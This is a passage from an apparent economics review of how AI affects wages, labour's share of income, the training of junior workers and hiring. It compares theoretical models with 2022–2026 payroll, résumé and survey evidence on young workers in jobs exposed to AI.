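Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. By this measure, all computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which would be far too little computing power to do all the work available. But the capacity figure is from 2023, and an AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

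### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

Total wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions even when AI cannot fully replace people. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, shows when this happens in a model where firms use labour, AI and ordinary capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between labour and AI. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of AI, firms use 2% more AI per hour of labour.

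More AI raises output per worker, which pushes wages up, but it also takes over some of what workers did, which pushes wages down. In Yango's baseline, with an elasticity of 2, a 10% increase in AI raises output per worker by 1.38%. Displacement offsets 1.03 percentage points of that, so wages rise by 0.35%. Because wages grow more slowly than output per worker, labour's share of income falls.

Labour's share falls if the elasticity is above 1, but wages fall only if it is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. With α = 0.33, the threshold for wages is about 3.

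The threshold is higher because Yango's calculation holds ordinary capital fixed. The third column of the next table uses the same production function but lets capital grow until its return is back at its original level. All rows show the effect of 10% more AI, assuming AI starts with about 21% of the combined income of labour and AI.

| Elasticity | Wage, capital fixed | Wage, capital adjusts | Labour's share of income |
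|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.4% | +4.1% | +2.1% |
| 2 | +0.35% | +1.0% | −1.0% |
| 5 | −0.3% | +0.4% | −1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | −0.7% | 0% | −2.1% |

Once capital adjusts, more AI does not lower wages, whatever the elasticity, but it still lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity is above 1. Caselli and Manning's optimism about wages could therefore be right even if income shifts steadily towards owners.

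Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible because most estimates for ordinary capital lie between 0.4 and 1.3. These estimates are weak evidence about AI agents, since they describe machines that needed people to operate them. Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

### When AI replaces only some people

Some workers can lose heavily even if workers on average do not. Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who are needed to build AI and can't be replaced by it, and everyone else. In this model, AI is itself a product of labour, so if AI companies compete, all income goes to workers and labour's share never falls.

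Suppose the three groups are equally large and equally important in production, and that building AI requires equal spending on labour from each of the first two groups. When AI is 50% more productive than the level at which firms start using it, output is about 5% higher than without AI. Wages are 46% higher for people who build AI and 5% higher for the third group, but 35% lower for people whom AI can replace, because their pay follows the price of AI, which has fallen.

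In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower and other wages are higher.

### Who owns what stays scarce?

The models disagree mainly about whom AI can replace and what still limits production once it has done so.

| Model | Whom AI can replace | What stays scarce | Wages | Who else receives income |
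|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs, unlimited work | People who know no more than the AI | Compute and human time | Total rises | Owners of compute |
| Ide and Talamàs, limited work | People who know no more than the AI | Opportunities, and knowledge that AI lacks | Zero for people who know less than the AI | Owners of opportunities |
| Barnett | Everyone | Land, energy and, for a time, capital | Fall in the long run | Owners of these resources |
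| Caselli and Manning | Not everyone | Labour | Average rises | Owners of capital |
| Restrepo | Everyone | Compute and human skill | Total rises, then levels off | Owners of compute |
| Yango | People in part | Labour and capital | Rise if the elasticity is below 3 | Owners of capital and AI |
| Jackson and Kanik | One group of workers | Labour that AI cannot replace | Fall for that group, rise for others | Nobody, unless AI is a monopoly |

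Barnett and Restrepo agree that AI can replace every worker, so they disagree about wages only because they disagree about whether anything other than compute and skill limits production.

Whether falling wages make people poorer depends on who receives the income from investments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also receive investment income. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Its conclusion holds only if most people own investments or receive a share of the income from investments owned by others.

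In Ide and Talamàs's extension, spreading ownership of opportunities would be enough. If everyone owned an equal share and AI could solve 42.5% of problems, a person who knew nothing would have no job but would receive an income of 0.85, more than twice her old wage. Taxing the income from opportunities and sharing the revenue equally could have a similar effect. A rate of 68% would leave nobody worse off than before AI, and 59% would be enough if AI could solve 85% of problems. Like a tax on compute, this tax would not reduce output in the model, but in practice it could discourage people from creating new opportunities.

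Caselli and Manning suggest that governments could tax only those who gain and use the money to compensate workers who lose. This works if total wages rise. In the extension, total wages fall to 0.575 or 0.150, so taxes on wages alone could not cover everyone's losses.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI charges more for it than competing companies would, so firms use less of it. Workers whom AI can replace lose less than under competition, but output is also lower. At first, the company's profits are too small to compensate these workers, so governments also have to tax the people who build AI. As AI improves, the profits grow until a tax on them is enough.

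## What changes when people can retrain and beginners need experience?

In the knowledge-hierarchy model, people can change roles, but what each person knows is fixed. In practice people learn, and AI changes how much they gain from it. Suppose someone in the worked example can solve 50% of problems and could train to solve 90%. Before AI, training would have raised her wage by 0.52. With basic AI at 0.425, it raises her wage by 1.15, because she moves from working alone to supervising cheap agents. With advanced AI at 0.85, it raises her wage by only 0.38.

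These figures assume that few others make the same move and that somebody will teach her. If many people move into the same work, its pay falls. And if AI does the tasks beginners used to learn from, fewer of them may become solvers.

### How one person's move affects everyone else

Suppose 100 translators and 100 editors each earn $50 an hour. AI reduces the demand for translators, so their pay would fall to $40 if nobody changed occupation. In both occupations, pay falls by 20 cents for each person who joins and rises by 20 cents for each person who leaves.

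One translator, who edits as well as any editor, switches to editing and now earns $49.80. The remaining translators earn 20 cents more than if she had stayed, and the editors earn 20 cents less than before, although AI has not changed their work.

If ten translators can edit this well and the other 90 would be half as productive, only the ten move to editing. Translators then earn $42 and editors $48. If all the translators could edit well, 25 would move and everyone would earn $45. Workers therefore share the loss more evenly when they can move more easily.

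*AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) estimates who can move between occupations, using the employment records of 2% of people in Germany from 1998 to 2021. Generalists, who are about equally suited to many occupations, fare better than specialists. Two groups equally exposed to AI can therefore have different prospects. For example, computer scientists might become engineers, while translators might be good only at translating.

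AI does not always reduce the demand for people in an exposed occupation. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, show that when AI lowers an occupation's costs by 1% relative to others, its relative wage falls by

(σ − ψ)/(σ + κ − 1) per cent.

Here σ measures how readily firms replace workers with machines, ψ how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, and κ how readily workers change occupation. With σ = 2, ψ = 1 and κ = 2, the relative wage falls by a third of a per cent. If workers change occupation more readily, with κ = 5, it falls by a sixth of a per cent. If ψ exceeds σ, the relative wage rises.

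Carpena and Galle apply the model to AI language models and find that real wages rise in every occupation, though less for administrative services and scientific technicians. Much of the effect spreads to less exposed jobs because so many people change occupation.

### Why moving offsets only part of the loss

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, is less optimistic about mobility. Fan estimates that about 40% of the difference in demand between more and less exposed occupations becomes a difference in pay. Workers in the harder-hit occupations recover only about 20% of their relative wage losses by changing occupation, or about 25% for AI. These losses are relative to other occupations, so they exclude any general rise in wages.

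The first estimate follows from a simple relationship:

share that reaches wages = 1/(1 + λ/σ).

In this formula, σ is how strongly firms' demand for an occupation responds to its wage, which Fan takes to be 1.34, and λ is how readily people move between occupations. On average across all pairs of occupations, λ is about 3.1, so 30% of the difference would reach wages. But AI affects similar occupations at the same time, which lowers the effective λ to about 2 and raises the share to 40%.

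A hypothetical economy shows why this clustering matters. It has two cognitive occupations, accounting and research, and two manual ones, plumbing and machine repair. People switch easily within each pair but not between the pairs. If AI reduces demand for accountants and plumbers, accountants can move into research and plumbers into machine repair. With the mobility that Fan estimates for cognitive skills, only about 21% of the difference in demand then reaches wages. If AI instead reduces demand for accountants and researchers, demand has also fallen in the jobs they could most easily move to, and about 55% of the difference reaches wages.

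Actual exposure to AI looks more like the second case. Fan used GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model, to rate 19,200 tasks, and it rated about a third of them as tasks AI could do, mostly in jobs that demand cognitive skills.

The speed of change also matters. Fan simulates AI reaching the scale of earlier automation by 2030. At first, people changing occupation absorb less than a third of the shift in demand, and absorbing a further third takes another two decades.

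The simulation assumes the size of the AI shock and treats AI purely as a replacement for labour. Fan estimated mobility from people's responses to automation between 1980 and 2000. If AI makes an occupation easier to enter, people may move between occupations more than they did in response to industrial robots.

### When a job becomes easier to enter

Economists use "expertise" to mean the knowledge that a job requires and most people lack. Autor (2024), in *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future*, illustrates it with school crossing guards and air traffic controllers. Controllers could cover a shortage of crossing guards, but guards could not do the controllers' job. The scarcity of controllers' expertise, more than the social value of their work, explains why they are paid more.

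In David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), a worker has to be able to do every task in her job, so the hardest task determines who can enter. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify and compete for the job, which doesn't happen if it takes over only easy tasks. Autor and Thompson found that the effect of past automation on an occupation's pay depended on whether it removed the harder or easier tasks.

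Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, extend this idea to AI that helps people with a task without taking it over. For instance, AI guidance might let nurse practitioners do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a doctor. In their model, AI raises pay by making workers more productive and lowers it by letting more people in. For small changes,

change in wage ≈ [(σ − 1) × time saved − new entrants]/(σ + ε).

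New entrants are the newly qualified people who would choose the job at its current wage, as a share of those already in it. σ measures how strongly demand for the occupation's output responds to its price, and ε measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. With σ = 2 and ε = 1, an AI that saves 12% of working time and brings in new entrants equal to 18% of current workers lowers the wage by 2%. If new entrants equal only 6%, the wage rises by 2%.

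Hosseini and Lichtinger used an AI model to rate the expertise required by 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without AI. They find that people just below the top of the pay scale face the most new competition. Those at the very top face little, because few people are close to qualifying even after AI lowers the requirements. The lowest-paid occupations gain indirectly, because some of their workers leave for better jobs.

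Pay gaps between occupations widen overall, because productivity gains are largest in highly paid jobs and outweigh the effect of easier entry. A separate simulation models easier entry alone, with retraining costs for each pair of occupations. In that simulation, inequality between occupations falls by about 9%, and about 80% of that fall happens within nine years.

### Simplification and wages over a career

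Inequality falls on balance in the most detailed model of this kind, Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Its workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), choose an occupation each year and learn on the job. AI affects their tasks in three ways:

- Augmentation makes everyone who does a task more productive by the same proportion.
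- Automation hands the task to AI.
- Simplification reduces the skill a person needs for the task.

Simplifying a task helps only people who lack some of the skill it requires. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that someone whose skill is one point too low for a task, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3% less productive at it. In their formula, the loss grows with the square of the gap, so someone two points short is about 16% less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the productivity of the person who was two points short rises by 14%, while a colleague who already met the old requirement gains nothing.

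The economists estimated how skills affect pay and career choices using a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. They combined it with 19,530 tasks from the O*NET database and asked AI models how AI would change each task. In their scenario of moderate progress, AI saves about a quarter of working time on average and can fully automate 22% of tasks.

Average wages then rise by 28% in the long run, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%. Augmentation adds about 22 percentage points to the rise in average wages and automation adds 8. Simplification subtracts about 3, because people who do easier tasks learn less. But without simplification, inequality would rise slightly instead of falling.

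Simplification can also make an occupation grow while its relative pay falls. Althoff and Reichardt give radiologists as an example. Between 2016 and 2024, their number grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all occupations, while their wages grew by 30%, compared with 37%. This matches the prediction, but radiologists still need a medical licence, so easier tasks don't obviously explain why their number grew.

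Job advertisements are better evidence of simplification. Since 2022, advertised expertise requirements have fallen, relative to other occupations, in those where the researchers expected AI to simplify the work most. Before then, the two groups followed similar trends.

The estimated 28% gain in average wages depends heavily on the assumption that everyone uses AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt inferred the costs of adopting AI from how many people used it at work in 2024. These came to about a quarter of a worker's output, and including them cut the average gain to 0.3%, though inequality still fell by 15%. Adoption has probably become easier since 2024, so the true gain may lie between 0.3% and 28%.

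The model has no unemployment, but changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of a year's wage. Outcomes vary most among older workers, because they have already invested in particular skills and have less time to benefit from switching.

Some details have changed between versions. In the 2025 version, Althoff and Reichardt estimated an average gain of 24% and found that mathematical skill would become more valuable. In the revision, all five skills lose some value, verbal skill most of all.

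Hosseini and Lichtinger reach a different conclusion about inequality partly because they compare pay only between occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt also count the narrowing of pay gaps within them. Hosseini and Lichtinger also find the largest productivity gains in highly paid occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt find that the gains are spread fairly evenly. Both studies rely on AI models' ratings of what AI can do, which are hard to check. The evidence that easier entry narrows pay gaps is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI as a whole narrows them.

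### How beginners pay for their training

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers learn simply by doing demanding tasks. In many professions, however, a beginner needs an experienced person to teach her, and that person needs a reason to teach.

A firm that pays to train someone in general skills may lose her to a rival once she has them. The firm usually recovers the cost of training through the work she does before she can leave. Silicon Continent gives the example of law firms that charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI can review the contracts, the firm can recover less of that cost from her work.

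Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives. It depends on their "expertise leverage ratio", which is the value of a fully trained person who uses AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training becomes shorter and may collapse.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A master keeps everything the novice produces and pays her only in knowledge. The novice can leave at any time and earn what she is then able to produce. A fully trained person produces 100 a year, and both discount future income at a rate r. With s years to go, the prospect of finishing is worth 100 × e^(−rs) a year to the novice. The master can teach her enough to produce that much but no more, or she will leave. If training lasts T years,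 the master's profit, valued at the start, is

T × 100 × e^(−rT).

This is largest when T = 1/r, so the master teaches the novice enough at the start to produce 100/e, or about 37, and teaches her the rest gradually.

Suppose r is 20% a year, so training lasts five years. An AI that produces 20 makes no difference, because the novice produces more from her first day. If the AI produces 50, a novice who produces 37 is of no use, so the master has to bring her up to 50 immediately. That leaves less knowledge to sell, and training lasts only about 3.5 years. If the AI produces 80, training lasts about 1.1 years.

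Shorter training benefits the novice, who learns sooner. But the master's profit falls from 184 to 173 when AI produces 50, and to 89 when AI produces 80. If AI produces enough, teaching is no longer worthwhile for the master.

AI can also keep the bargain viable by making experts more productive. If AI produces 50 alone but raises a trained person's output from 100 to 150, the ratio of the trained person's output to AI's is 3, which is high enough for training to continue. Garicano and Rayo later changed the ratio's denominator to the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In the simplified version, this equals AI's own output.

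### Why firms may train too few people

The bargain is harder to make if nobody can verify what the novice has learned. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies an economy in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts. A contract cannot guarantee that an expert passes this knowledge on, because a court cannot measure it.

Suppose a novice would add 30 to an expert's output, AI would add 35, and the experience would be worth 20 to the novice. Hiring her creates 50 in total, so it is the better choice for the two of them together. She would pay the expert 10 for the lessons, but the expert could take the money and teach her nothing. If she therefore refuses to pay, the expert uses AI. The people she would have taught later in her career also lose, and they have no say in the decision.

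An earlier version of Ide's paper concludes that competitive markets automate early-career tasks more than is best for society. The loss may compound because each generation learns from the one before. In Ide's model, growth depends on the most knowledgeable experts running production.

Ide and Talamàs's account of basic AI has a problem if tacit knowledge passes only between people who work together. In their account, the most knowledgeable people leave human teams to supervise agents, so nobody would learn what these experts know, and it would disappear when they retire.

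The worked example leaves out this loss because it describes a single generation. The 10% rise in total wages from basic AI could therefore overstate the long-run gain.

### When better technology lowers output

Automating beginners' work can reduce output even if contracts are perfect. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show this in a model where people have to work as juniors before they can be seniors. They can instead choose a job that needs no experience.

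In the paper's model, automation lowers juniors' pay to the cost of the machine that can replace them. Seniors' pay rises because the junior work they need has become cheaper. The table applies the model's wage formulas to a career in which juniors initially receive a third of the income. The last row assumes that 1.50 received as a senior is worth 1 to someone just starting out.

| | No automation | Machine 10% cheaper than juniors | Machine 50% cheaper |
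|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's pay | 33.3 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Senior's pay | 66.7 | 70.3 | 94.3 |
| Total over a career | 100.0 | 100.3 | 110.9 |
| Value at the start of the career | 77.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 |

With the slightly cheaper machine, a career pays a little more in total but is worth less to a beginner, because more of the money comes late. Some people therefore choose the job that needs no experience, and long-run output falls because they would have produced more over their lives by pursuing the career. A much cheaper machine raises output enough to outweigh this effect.

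Output rises at first because the economy still has all the seniors it trained before automation. They get higher pay without having accepted lower pay as juniors. The damage appears only after they retire, so good results in the first years after AI arrives would not rule it out.

Automating *senior* tasks does the opposite. It shifts pay towards the start of a career, which encourages more people to start one. So the damage is a risk when AI does beginners' work, especially if the AI is barely cheaper than they are.

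Asriyan and colleagues support the theory with American data on industrial robots. As the theory predicts, in industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of employees rose and pay increased more steeply with age. But AI agents could take over a different mix of junior and senior work than robots did.

Ide would expect a well-designed training subsidy to correct a market failure. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, the market is already efficient in the economists' sense, so any policy that prevents the fall in output makes somebody, such as today's seniors, worse off. Governments might still want to help future workers at those seniors' expense.

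### Could AI train the next solvers?

AI may be a better teacher for beginners even if it takes away their tasks. It can answer questions at any hour, and it does not lose income by teaching someone who might leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger simulate easier entry by assuming that AI shortens the time people need to retrain. They also cite a study from Brazil in which AI used in production raised the employment of young and low-skilled workers by helping them with complex tasks.

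It is less clear whether such workers learn from the help. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, people learn most from tasks somewhat above their level and very little from tasks far beyond it. Help can therefore speed up learning when it brings a task that was far too hard within reach, but it slows learning when it makes a suitable task easy. Average skills fall in their estimates, which suggests that the slowing effect is larger. They also cite an experiment in which people who used AI learned new skills more slowly. This fits the finding that people who had used coding agents were less prepared to continue without them.

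Teaching by AI also has a limit, because a solver is by definition useful for the problems the AI cannot solve. An AI that can solve 42.5% of problems might teach people how to solve all of those, but they would still have to learn how to solve the rest from other people or by trial and error.

Firms could test this by randomly assigning beginners to work with AI, with an experienced colleague or with both. A year or two later, they could give all three groups problems that AI fails to solve and compare how many each group solves. Ordinary tasks would be a poor test, because AI could do those anyway.

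How much the result matters depends on how fast AI improves, because basic AI increases the number of human solvers and advanced AI reduces it. If AI stays basic for decades, the economy will need many more solvers just as beginners lose the work they used to learn from. But most of today's beginners would not have become solvers anyway if AI becomes advanced before they would have finished training.

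## What do data on hiring, pay and management show so far?

The models in the earlier sections compare a whole economy before and after AI. Nobody can observe today's economy without AI, so researchers compare people or firms that AI affects strongly with others that it affects less. These comparisons show how one group has fared relative to the other, but they miss any effect that both groups share.

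### Why equilibrium effects are hard to measure

Such a comparison can be misleading. In the worked example, when autonomous AI can solve 42.5% of problems, the most knowledgeable 30% of people supervise agents and nobody else works with AI.

| | Average wage before AI | Average wage with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use agents | 1.05 | 1.48 | +0.43 |
| People who never use them | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
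| Everyone | 0.69 | 0.76 | +0.07 |

AI raises users' wages by 0.43 and lowers non-users' wages by 0.09. A researcher who compared the two groups and assumed that AI had no effect on non-users would therefore put users' gain at 0.52.

Comparing AI users with non-users can also show no effect when everyone's pay has changed. In the theory, if AI can solve 85% of problems, a worker with knowledge just below 0.345 has an AI solver and a worker just above it has a human one. AI has raised both wages from about 0.53 to 0.57, so the comparison shows no difference. If one arrangement paid similar people more, they would all choose it, so the theory predicts that AI users earn the same as equally knowledgeable non-users, however much AI changes wages.

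Economists call this the "missing intercept problem". Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) acknowledge that it limits their study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, described below, because a difference between firms need not equal the effect on the whole economy.

Official statistics provide little evidence of how AI affects workers. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reports that American surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not connect the answers to what happens to their employees. The effects may remain disputed for years. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) points out that economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports destroyed.

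### What the theory predicts

The worked example gives predictions to hold against the data. They describe autonomous AI after everyone has adjusted.

| | Before AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are workers | 76% | 43% | 85% |
| People who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% |
| Widest span of control | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Who earns more than before | | the top 39% | the bottom 63% and the top 5% |

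(With basic AI, the remaining 11% work alone.)

No large dataset records who solves whose problems, so researchers use age, job title or seniority instead. Junior employees are more likely to be workers in the model's sense, and senior ones solvers, but these measures are imprecise. The main model also assumes that everyone has a job, so it predicts changes in roles and pay, and a fall in employment can fit it only indirectly.

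### Young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed recent evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups using GPT-4's ratings of how exposed their tasks are to AI language models.

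Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older employees had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

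The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young employees in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions similar falls in hiring in the United Kingdom.

The 19% figure compares two groups, and AI may affect both. Of every 100 young employees in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, for every 100 employed at the start, there were about 51 in exposed jobs and 47 in less exposed ones. If some of the four extra people in less exposed jobs would otherwise have taken exposed ones, the comparison counts them twice, once as a loss in the first group and once as growth in the second.

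The figures fit the prediction that basic AI leaves fewer people in routine work. They do not show that the missing juniors became solvers, and data on recent graduates suggest that many did not. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The model allows for such losses, since someone with knowledge 0.5 leaves routine work under basic AI and earns less than before. But in the model she works alone in the same kind of business instead of moving to another sector.

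There are some signs of higher demand for solvers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, even after they allowed for differences in education. They also used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Each additional standard deviation of handing tasks over went with about 10% lower employment among young people, while working with AI had no such association. Among people aged 41 to 49, employment was about 2% higher in occupations where people worked with AI more.

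Both results bear more directly on the theory than the overall gap does, because they distinguish between kinds of knowledge and kinds of AI use, although neither shows that AI caused the change.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

ChatGPT's effect on hiring is hard to isolate because other conditions were also changing when it was released in November 2022. American interest rates had been rising since March, and technology firms were about to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work had spread, which may make beginners harder to train, and the pandemic had disrupted young people's education.

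Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations on firms they could track back to 2018. The table shows how far employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| What the researchers allowed for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
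| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the measure of their effect comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Over-hiring in technology is not the main cause either, because the gap barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations and narrowed only slightly when they left out technology firms.

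Adjusting for education matters more. It halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. But comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates may also remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates, and these data are not enough to narrow the range.

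Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that it explains much of the link. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the same method to payroll data and still found a link with AI. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work.

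Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level. The other 17 came after the release of ChatGPT and are harder to explain as a return to normal, especially since relative employment kept falling after interest rates had stopped rising.

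The largest doubt is how well ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The payroll sample has too many large firms and hardly any with fewer than ten employees. The national effect may therefore be much smaller than 19%, at least up to 2024, even if the direction is right.

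### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI caused the drop in junior hiring, junior hiring should have fallen most at the firms that use AI most. Studies from the United States and Denmark conflict on whether it did.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used online résumés and job postings covering 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which is under 4% of the sample, but these firms employed 16% of the workers in it.

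Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. As in the payroll data, slower hiring explains most of the fall in junior employment. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm cancels out shocks that hit the whole firm, such as weak sales, but not shocks that made firms cut juniors in particular.

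The fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If firms expected too much of AI, some of the hiring may return.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. People who used chatbots fared no differently from similar people who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours above 2%.

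They also found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even those that also provided training and their own AI tools.

Something other than AI may have caused the decline, or AI may have reduced hiring even at workplaces that had not adopted it, for example because they expected to adopt it later. The Danish comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only differences between adopters and non-adopters.

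The American and Danish results may also differ because they concern different kinds of adoption. A workplace that encourages its staff to use a chatbot gives them a source of advice, while a firm that hires someone to build AI into its operations is more likely to hand work over to AI. Firms that make such hires are also unusual in other ways. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses records of business ChatGPT accounts, finds that adopters among American public companies are larger, more valuable and more research-intensive. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were already adding senior staff faster than other firms in 2015.

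### Are juniors becoming solvers?

Basic AI should push people from routine work into problem solving, so the contents of jobs test its effects more directly than the number of jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched job postings to standard lists of tasks. At adopting firms, tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior postings after 2023, which is the effect cheap AI workers should have. But tasks typical of senior jobs did not measurably move into junior postings, and promotions of juniors increased only slightly.

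The consulting firm PwC, by contrast, finds that employers now ask for more senior work in entry-level roles, a change it calls "seniorization" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds*). If so, the job has moved towards problem solving, but young applicants may not be able to do it. In the model, too, only people who know enough gain by becoming solvers.

The Danish survey adds some evidence on new work. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 17% of those whose employers promoted it. These tasks included checking AI's output and fitting it into the way people work. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of AI, which is direct evidence that AI changes the jobs of non-users. This supports the theory's general claim about bystanders, but not its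 specific claim that their solvers leave them.

Checking AI's output is also only loosely related to solving problems, since a checker may spend most of her time confirming correct answers. So the evidence supports the predicted fall in the number of people doing routine work better than the predicted rise in the number solving problems.

### White-collar employment as a whole

National totals avoid the missing intercept, because they include everyone. The difficulty is that nobody knows what the totals would have been without AI.

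A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, compares US white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if that growth had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people who were never hired, rather than to layoffs.

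The 1.5 million shortfall is sensitive to the assumed trend. It equals 4.5% of the expected jobs and built up over nearly seven years, so it would disappear if annual white-collar job growth would have been about two thirds of a percentage point lower anyway. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

Its figures on job postings are closer to a test of AI's effect on hiring. In industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This agrees with the payroll and résumé studies, though the industries that use AI most are also among those that hired most freely during the pandemic.

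Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that finance, information and professional services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output kept growing. An ordinary slump would have reduced both. But over-hiring remains a possible explanation, because firms can cut staff they never needed and still increase output.

None of this amounts to mass unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises a study by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against very rapid displacement up to the summer of 2025, but it is little evidence about the number of solvers, because the statistics still count an analyst who starts to supervise agents as an analyst.

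### Who has gained or lost pay?

The theory's predictions are more specific for pay than for employment, but the data on pay are weaker. Basic AI should raise pay for workers in roughly the top two fifths of the knowledge range and lower it for those below them. Advanced AI should raise pay at both ends of the range and lower it in the middle.

In the payroll data, base pay differs little between more and less exposed jobs at any age. This could mean that AI has had no effect on pay, but base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. Firms also adjust salaries slowly, whereas the model describes wages after they have fully adjusted. The Danish finding that chatbot users earn no more than similar non-users cannot test the predictions, because the same result would follow from the theory.

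In the Danish records, chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed people. There were too few of them to affect the average. AI may not explain these differences, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to look for better jobs.

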